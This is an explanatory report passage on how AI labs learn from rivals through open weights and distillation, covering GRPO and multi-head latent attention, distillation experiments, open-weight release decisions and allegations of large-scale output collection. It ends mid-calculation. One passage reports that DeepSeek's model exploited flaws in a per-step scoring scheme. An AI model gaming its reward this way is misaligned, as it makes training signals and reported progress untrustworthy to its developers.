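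A lab that runs its own copy of Kimi K3 can also estimate what the model costs to operate by measuring the memory and chip time each answer takes. A closed model's price is a less reliable guide because it includes an unknown profit or loss. The lab can test Kimi K3 on private problems without sending them to a competitor, and record the full output probabilities that distillation in the strict sense requires.

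Further training is probably the most useful of the three. A lab that starts from someone else's weights can test its own post-training methods without pre-training a model itself. This is unusually informative with Moonshot's models because Moonshot released both K3 and K3.1 Pro, so a rival can train K3 in its own way and compare the result with K3.1 Pro. If the rival's version is worse, the rival learns that Moonshot's recipe has something its own lacks, but it doesn't learn what that is.

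Weights reveal little about how a company trained them. A model has the same architecture whichever reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its parameters, and the files contain no record of abandoned experiments. Rivals can see DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in any copy of the model because it is part of the architecture. Group relative policy optimization is a training procedure, so other labs know about it only because DeepSeek published a description of it.

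### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning needs an estimate of how well the model was expected to answer each question, because a correct answer to a hard question is more worth reinforcing than a correct answer to an easy one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, gets this estimate from a second model, called a value model or critic, that learns to predict scores. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. Shao and colleagues add that it is hard to train for language, because an answer usually receives a score only at its last token.

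Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the *DeepSeekMath* paper, does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of those answers serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers, of which one is right and scores 1, while the other three score 0.

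Group mean: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

Standard deviation: √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] ≈ 0.433

Advantage of the right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

Advantage of each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. As in PPO, a limit on each update stops the model from changing too much at once.

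GRPO keeps one fewer copy of the model in memory than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). PPO keeps three: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy used to limit how far the first drifts, and the critic. GRPO drops the critic. This saves more than a third of the memory used in training, because the critic is also being trained and needs extra memory for its updates. But GRPO needs more answers to each question, and DeepSeek sampled 64.

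DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a test of competition mathematics after GRPO training on about 144,000 questions. This before-and-after comparison shows that the training helped, but not that GRPO beats PPO. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) makes the more modest claim that GRPO can perform about as well as PPO with fewer computing resources.

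DeepSeek published all this in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. But *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) links GRPO's rise to the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. In September 2026, *CRAFT* (2026), a paper about mobile networks, called GRPO the de facto choice for training models to reason. The formula had been public for almost a year before R1, so other labs may have been waiting for evidence that it worked on a large model.

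Several developers then reported using GRPO. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) cites R1's success as evidence that GRPO can improve reasoning. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral named GRPO as the algorithm behind its first reasoning models and credited DeepSeek with "crucial insights" into training such models at scale.

Mistral modified DeepSeek's method. It removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so it no longer needed to keep a copy of that model. It discarded groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and it allowed the probability of unlikely tokens to increase more, an adjustment it took from another team's published work. It also built its own training system and cut about 699,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 that were suitable and neither too easy nor too hard. Mistral didn't have to invent the algorithm, because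 DeepSeek had published it, but it still had to do a great deal of engineering. It then published its own changes, including some experiments that failed, so other labs could use them.

### Multi-head latent attention

A language model refers back to earlier tokens to predict the next one. Reprocessing them every time would be slow, so every layer stores keys and values for each earlier token. The keys determine how relevant the token is, and the values carry the information to take from it. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text and can take up much of a chip's memory when documents are long.

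Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, which originally had separate keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed having all heads share one set. A later compromise, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own set. Both save memory, but *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) notes that they make the model perform worse.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. Instead of making the heads share, MLA compresses what they need. If h is the model's internal representation of a token, the calculation is roughly:

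c = W₁h

keys = W₂c

values = W₃c

The matrix W₁ compresses h into a much shorter list of numbers, c. The model stores c and a small extra key that records the token's position. W₂ and W₃ then recover keys and values for every head from c. Training adjusts all three matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression tends to keep whatever helps with prediction. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full equations and reports performance comparable to standard attention.

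*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the memory that DeepSeek-V3 needs per token with that of two open-weight models that use grouped-query attention. The numbers of layers and stored values below come from the models' published specifications.

| Model | Values stored per token in each layer | Layers | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
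| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 32.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 51.6 GB |

Each value takes two bytes, so DeepSeek-V3 needs 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. That is less than a quarter of what the Qwen model needs and about a seventh of what Llama needs. Part of the difference comes from MLA, which stores about 3.6 times fewer values in each layer, and the rest comes from DeepSeek-V3 having fewer layers. Outsiders can separate the two effects only because all three companies disclosed their designs.

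Moonshot adopted MLA for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and its technical report describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Like Mistral, Moonshot ran its own tests and made changes. It used 64 attention heads instead of DeepSeek's 128 because the extra heads greatly increased the compute needed to process long texts and improved the model only slightly. Companies can also fit MLA to models they have already trained, using a method from *Towards Economical Inference*.

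Moonshot has since developed its own method, Kimi Delta Attention, and Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) says that Kimi K3's architecture is built on it. When Moonshot first described the method in 2025, it still used DeepSeek's MLA in one of every four layers. Moonshot published this combination, so DeepSeek could then study it.

### What closed labs take from open ones

Both DeepSeek methods started from American research. GRPO modifies OpenAI's PPO, and MLA deals with a problem that Shazeer had worked on at Google. Ideas can easily spread in the other direction too. Epoch AI points out that labs with plenty of compute can copy labs with less, especially when the smaller labs release their models.

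Mistral's Magistral Medium is a clear documented case of an unreleased model that uses an open method. Mistral published the weights of Magistral Small but not those of the stronger Medium, which it reports training with GRPO. Deutscher reports that Qwen4-Max, another unreleased model, uses Gated DeltaNet, a method of reducing the computation that attention requires, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024.

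Meta reportedly used rivals' models as well as their ideas. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training a model code-named Avocado partly by distilling open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, whereas Mistral and Alibaba described their own methods.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't seem to have said whether their best models use DeepSeek's GRPO or MLA. They would be free to use the published ideas without telling anyone, since copyright protects a paper's text, not the method it describes. Outsiders could detect MLA if they had the models' weights, which they don't, and GRPO would leave no obvious trace even there. A sudden fall in the price of long prompts might suggest that a lab had adopted MLA, but better chips, another form of compression or a decision to sell at a loss could have the same effect.

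Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued the attention designs of 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly from papers, model cards and published configurations, and marked a design as undisclosed where the company hadn't released enough information. Any list of known adopters is therefore biased towards companies that publish, so it can't show that open ideas spread mainly among open labs.

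The survey comes from researchers at Alibaba, so it is itself an example of a company systematically studying its competitors' designs. The designs remained varied even among the 11 high-performing open-weight models it compared most closely, so access to the same public ideas hasn't led every lab to build the same model.

### Who releases weights now

Moonshot is still releasing its best models. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made the weights public in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before the release. Maier considers the launch post unusually frank about how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the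 decision to wider worries about AI-powered attacks. Moonshot can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Moonshot also uses Kimi K3's licence to protect some of its income. Any company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). Seven companies were already offering the model through one online marketplace, mostly at Moonshot's own price. The licence covers the software and anything built from it, but it doesn't stop a competitor from using ideas from the technical report in a different model.

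Alibaba has changed its approach to releasing model weights more than once. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving towards closed models. In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such release from its top Max line, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) ("Qwen's 2.4T flagship model, which cuts tokens and API prices with a new architecture"). Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. It still plans to release smaller models from the same series, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

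Alibaba's most likely reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed is commercial. It sells access at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), and other cloud companies can't offer the model for less without the weights. Smaller open models can still attract developers who may later pay for Qwen4-Max. Safety could also have played a part, but Stan reports that Alibaba removed attack-related training data from Qwen4-Max, which is much the same precaution Moonshot took with the model whose weights it released.

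Meta used to be the best-known American advocate of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protected users' privacy, let outsiders look for safety problems and allowed other developers to improve Meta's work. He also pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it had less to lose than OpenAI by releasing them. A year later he wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. By April 2026, Epoch AI reported, Meta was expected to keep its Avocado model closed, though it apparently planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

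Competition can also push companies to release their weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights, and cited DeepSeek as a motivation. Days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it wanted developers to be able to run and adapt the models on their own machines. It had delayed the release for more safety tests, in which its researchers trained the larger model to be dangerous to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

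OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, so gpt-oss gives rivals only a partial view of OpenAI's methods. They can see that the model uses grouped-query attention rather than multi-head latent attention (MLA). They can also read its full chains of reasoning, which OpenAI hides in its commercial models. But OpenAI disclosed little about the training data or the reinforcement learning. A company can also leave any design it wants to keep secret out of the models it releases.

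## Training experiments: how much distillation transfers

Paying customers can see what a closed model writes. A competitor can collect that text and train its own model on it, as American companies accuse several Chinese labs of doing. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary. Google distils its larger Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash series, as Toner told the senators.

Experiments are good evidence of how much a student model can learn through distillation, because researchers choose the teacher, the student and the data. But most of the students are far smaller than a frontier model, so the results may not apply to a lab whose model is already almost as capable as the teacher.

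### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard form. They worked on image and speech recognition, but the same method suits a language model choosing its next word. The teacher gives every possible word a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

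Here zᵢ is the score of word i, and the sum covers all the words. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the student can learn more from the differences between unlikely words.

Suppose a text begins "The cat slept on the", and the model knows only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
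| sofa | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% |
| bed | 3 | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| moon | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% |

A student that starts by giving each word a one-in-three chance has to raise "sofa" a lot, lower "moon" a lot and lower "bed" only slightly. This one example provides evidence that cats sleep on beds much more often than on the moon.

Training reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − w) × H(correct word, student)

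H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, which measures how badly the student's probabilities q predict the target probabilities p. The first part compares teacher and student at the raised temperature. The second compares the student with the correct word at a temperature of 1. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the first part's effect on the student's weights by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the second part much less weight. In the example, the first cross-entropy starts at 1.10 and falls to 0.77 if the student matches the teacher exactly.

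In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities the large one gave each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to underrate that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had never seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities, which reflected which 2s and 8s looked a bit like a 3.

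### Learning from text alone

A competitor can usually get only the text of the teacher's answers. It chooses questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest, one token at a time. This is ordinary fine-tuning with another model's answers as the examples. If the teacher wrote "sofa", training counts "bed" and "moon" as equally wrong. Asking the question many times would show that the teacher sometimes writes "bed", but repeating this for every word of a long answer would be far too expensive.

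A company distilling its own model has better options. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each token, so it gets feedback on its own mistakes. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) notes that this requires running the teacher at every update, so saved answers aren't enough. Alibaba used both fine-tuning and on-policy distillation to transfer abilities from its flagship Qwen3 models to the smaller ones, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Competitors can do the same with an open-weight teacher, but not with a typical closed one.

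### DeepSeek's R1 students

The best-known test of text-only distillation is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion tokens in all. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, an intermediate version of R1 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. It then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the full set of examples.

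DeepSeek's paper describes only supervised fine-tuning on the examples, so these students learned from text, although Epoch AI says they had access to R1's probabilities. Learning from text makes the results more relevant to competitors, but a customer of a closed model wouldn't normally get the full reasoning that DeepSeek used.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
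|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

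Small students kept much more of R1's performance on MATH than on the harder GPQA. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH, 83.9% to 74.6%, but scored far below GPT-4o's 49.9% on GPQA. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA because each question has four options. R1 scored 46.5 points above that level, the 32-billion-parameter student 37.1 points and the smallest student only 8.8.

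The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two smallest Qwen students started from versions already specialised in mathematics, while the larger ones started from general models. Comparing the students with R1 by size is also difficult, because R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion student uses all of its parameters for each token, so it needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as much calculation per token.

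DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher. It gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 answers per step, or over five million attempts in total. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled model's 72.6% and 62.1%. A company with a good teacher available would therefore waste compute by starting with reinforcement learning on a model of this size. The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher, which a competitor doesn't pay.

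### When the provider hides the reasoning

Closed providers often hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary of it. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested how much a student model's performance depends on seeing that reasoning. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from inexpensive OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. When trained on answers alone, the student scored 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When trained on outputs that included the reasoning, it scored between 52% and 55%.

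The gain was much smaller on the harder MATH test, where the student scored 11.3% when trained on answers alone and 12.1% to 16.3% when trained with reasoning. The untrained student had scored below 1% on GSM8K, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Part of its large gain on GSM8K may therefore have come from learning to write out a solution at all. Allouah and colleagues found that the student learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something.

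Hiding a model's reasoning does less to prevent distillation when the model acts as an agent, because a student can also learn from its actions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks when its training examples included the teacher's reasoning and at 33.6% when they didn't. Cutting each piece of reasoning off after 250 characters lowered the success rate to 26.8%, probably because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. A provider that wanted to hinder distillation might do better to show truncated reasoning than none, but its paying customers would dislike that.

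Providers can also alter the wording of the visible reasoning to make it less useful for training. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, this cut a student's score from 58% to 35%, even after the student's trainers removed garbled examples. It also lowered the teacher's own score from 87% to 83%. But when the trainers gave more weight to the most useful examples, the student's score rose to 51%.

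### Olmo 3 and the limits of imitation

A lab can combine distillation with its own reinforcement learning, and the Allen Institute for AI has published unusually complete results from doing so. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. They then trained it to prefer better answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after a longer reinforcement learning stage.

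| Test | After imitation | After preference training | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% | 37.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 56.7% | 67.3% |

Imitation produced most of the final score in mathematics but only about half of it in following instructions. The longer reinforcement learning raised scores a great deal on three of the four tests. Ettinger and colleagues stopped it because they ran out of compute, not because the model had stopped improving. Neither method raised the GPQA score much after the first stage. That test depends more on knowledge, which a model mostly gets from pre-training.

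When the team fine-tuned Olmo further on reasoning from Qwen 3 32B, its performance got worse. The same answers became useful again when the team paired each one with a worse answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one. A follower may therefore gain more from using a teacher's text in a new way than from collecting more of it.

How much a student model learns also depends on which examples it trains on. In *DeltaPrompts* (2026), adding questions on which the teacher and student already agreed didn't improve the student, and adding questions that the teacher couldn't reliably solve made it worse. The number of examples a competitor has collected is therefore a poor guide to how much it has gained from them.

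### Tasks unlike the training data

A student model that has learned to do well only on the tests its trainers had in mind would be much less useful than its scores suggest. Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter student 44 tasks unlike those it had trained on. The student succeeded at about ten and its teacher at 20, but the student had learned from only 37 of the teacher's successful attempts. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, the student did best when its reasoning was limited to 1,500 characters, succeeding at 44% of them, compared with 17% when the limit was 3,000. Small models apparently have more trouble than larger ones keeping long reasoning coherent.

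This may be why the strongest teacher isn't always the best one, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter specialist taught a student of the same size better than a 14-billion-parameter general model did. But students also inherited their teachers' weaknesses. A teacher trained too narrowly on one kind of task produced a student that did very well on that task and much worse on others.

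Distillation in one subject does sometimes improve performance in another. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student only on mathematics, with a small mathematics expert as its teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score on GPQA, a science test, from 38.9% to 54.4%. Its instruction-following score fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.9%. Both studies relied on teachers' probabilities or specialised versions, which competitors can't normally get from a closed provider, so a competitor distilling from a closed model might see smaller gains.

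### How much compute distillation saves

The distillation itself takes very little compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the cost into running the teacher to produce examples and training the student on them. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. For DeepSeek's 32-billion student, going through the data twice:

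Running the teacher: 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Training the student: 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2 ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations

The total is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. This leaves out the answers DeepSeek discarded and, more importantly, the student's own pre-training. Pre-training takes by far the most compute, and distillation on this scale doesn't replace it.

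Buying the examples wouldn't cost much either. At $4.50 per million output tokens, for example, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $19,000.

What matters for competition is how much less compute a lab needs in total to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce it several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and calls its own evidence patchy. It relies on three comparisons:

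- The R1 students matched models that had used several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA, and on MATH the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither figure applies generally.
- Olmo 3 competed with the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats six-fold as an upper limit, since other improvements contributed too.
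- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The Olmo comparison leaves the saving at equal performance unclear, because Olmo 3.1 beats Qwen 3 32B on some tests but is more than ten points behind on GPQA. The mini models have the same problem, because they do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. They also show what OpenAI can do with full access to its own models, which competitors don't have.

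A several-fold saving in compute would be very valuable to a lab with a tenth of its rival's, but Epoch AI doubts that it would close the whole gap. Epoch also doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities. And a leading lab can keep its best model private, leaving followers to learn from an older one.

Distilling reasoning can be a poor use of compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones, so training on them takes more compute. For the same compute, training a larger model on ordinary answers usually worked at least as well. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Frontier labs' models are well above that size, so this finding mainly applies to companies building small ones.

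### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student can outperform its teacher, at least on particular tests. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the mathematics expert scored 51.8% on GPQA, while the student it had taught scored 54.4%. A modified method raised the student's score to 56.5%. The student started as the more capable model, so it could combine the expert's reasoning with its own knowledge. Something similar can happen in pre-training, where *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a weak teacher could improve a student's predictions on unfamiliar text.

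A competitor that can check answers can also get training examples better than the teacher's typical work by keeping only the correct ones. R1, for example, solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts.

Olmo is a more realistic example of a follower catching up. After imitation, it scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, below the 79.8% of R1, one of its teachers. It caught up only after preference training and a long run of reinforcement learning, when Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6%. The two teams tested their models separately, and the gap is small enough to be noise. Olmo 3.1 was still about 15 points behind R1 on GPQA. DeepSeek likewise expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its own distilled students, which it had trained only by imitation.

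### Behaviour without the method

Student models copy their teachers' habits as well as their answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counted how often models wrote "wait" while reasoning, typically just before rechecking a step. The habit was common in models trained on other models' reasoning and almost absent from several that had learned by reinforcement learning alone. Yet DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no examples to imitate in post-training, started using the word heavily after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A student can pick up such a habit in a few days of fine-tuning, even if its teacher needed a long training run to develop it.

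A student model may copy more than its teacher's vocabulary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after a student was fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning, its attention concentrated more on the same key sentences as the teacher's. This was a small preliminary check on one pair of models, but it suggests that the student had learned something about which steps matter.

Distillation doesn't show how the teacher learned to reason that way. Someone with only R1's answers could see that it checks its work and train a model to do the same. They might guess that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, but they wouldn't find the GRPO formula, the scoring rules or the settings that kept training stable. They would need their own version of all these to keep improving the model once imitation stopped helping.

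The answers, like an open model's weights, don't show which training methods failed. DeepSeek tried rewarding R1 for each correct step instead of just the final answer, but found the steps hard to define and harder to check, and the model tended to exploit flaws in the scoring. If DeepSeek hadn't described this failure in its paper, a competitor could have trained on all 800,000 examples and still spent months on the same idea.

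## Company and government allegations: distillation by DeepSeek and others

American companies and government agencies say that several Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale. Such an accusation usually claims that people linked to a lab collected a rival's outputs, that the lab trained a particular model on them, and that the model would have been clearly worse without them. Each claim needs different evidence. A provider can see requests arriving at its own servers, so it is well placed to show collection. Training happens on the accused lab's machines, where the provider can't observe it directly. Showing that a model depended on the outputs would require comparing it with a version trained without them, which only the accused lab could easily do.

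### OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it didn't publish any. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating.

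The timing fits, since DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 builds on, that December. But the report was about collection, and its link to DeepSeek was tentative. Later accounts sound more certain. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says both companies claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. At the time, Fortune described an investigation into whether that had happened.

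In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, repeated this finding to the same committee a year later. Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, added that DeepSeek's V3 often calls itself ChatGPT, and took this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. This is weak evidence, because the web was full of ChatGPT output by 2024 and a model trained on web pages could easily pick up the name there.

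DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 together with the referees' questions and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included them deliberately. The denial is fairly narrow because it covers only reasoning examples, and a rival's text can be useful for other things, such as improving a model's writing.

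The obvious place where a rival's reasoning could have got in is the stage before the main reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand long worked examples. DeepSeek reported in its original paper that it got some of these examples by prompting models it didn't name. Those models could have been DeepSeek's own. Mahmood cites the paper when he estimates that DeepSeek's first campaign against OpenAI probably produced a few thousand examples.

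Even if OpenAI's models wrote some of those examples, R1 doesn't seem to have depended on them for its reasoning. R1-Zero, which was trained without them, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam through reinforcement learning alone. R1 scored 79.8%. On the GPQA science test, R1-Zero did slightly better than R1, with 73.3% against 71.5%. But R1-Zero was much worse at programming, and its answers were hard to read and switched between languages, so the examples did help in some ways.

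OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected that reasoning just by saving the model's replies. Mistral later trained Magistral Medium to reason by reinforcement learning, without using another model's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of *Nature*'s referees, said he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that other teams' replications suggested it hadn't needed to.

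None of this rules out a smaller influence from ChatGPT. R1-Zero started from V3, so it inherited whatever V3 had learned from ChatGPT's answers on the web. Any lab that trains on recent web pages, including American labs, has the same problem.

OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. It claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI also said it had seen accounts associated with those employees getting round its access restrictions. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters. According to Mahmood, the memo described similar behaviour by several other large Chinese developers and some university labs, and OpenAI said that they now used its models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback.

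The memo is much stronger evidence of collection than the January 2025 statements because it links accounts to DeepSeek employees. It is less useful as evidence of how DeepSeek made R1. Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, describes the alleged activity as an effort to train R1's successor. OpenAI also wrote the memo for lawmakers whose help it wanted, and it did not release the underlying records.

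### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published far more numbers than OpenAI. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three labs: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says that Chinese labs have instead used resellers, accounts opened with false or stolen details, and saved conversations bought from other companies.

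The labs apparently wanted different capabilities. DeepSeek's requests concentrated on reasoning and grading answers, Moonshot's on coding, computer vision and controlling software, and MiniMax's on coding and tool use. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try new models, so this shift is less convincing evidence than the links to individual staff.

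Just Security, a law and policy site, treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. Similar reports from two companies make it more likely that the collection happened, but neither company could observe the training runs.

The alleged numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges, using almost 25,000 accounts, between 22 April and 5 June, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Anthropic said it had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the electronics company Xiaomi. On 30 September OpenAI separately accused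 Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

An exchange is one request and the model's reply, which could be a single line or many pages. To compare these counts with the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, suppose that each reply was as long as the average example in that set, 5,355 tokens. For DeepSeek's February figure:

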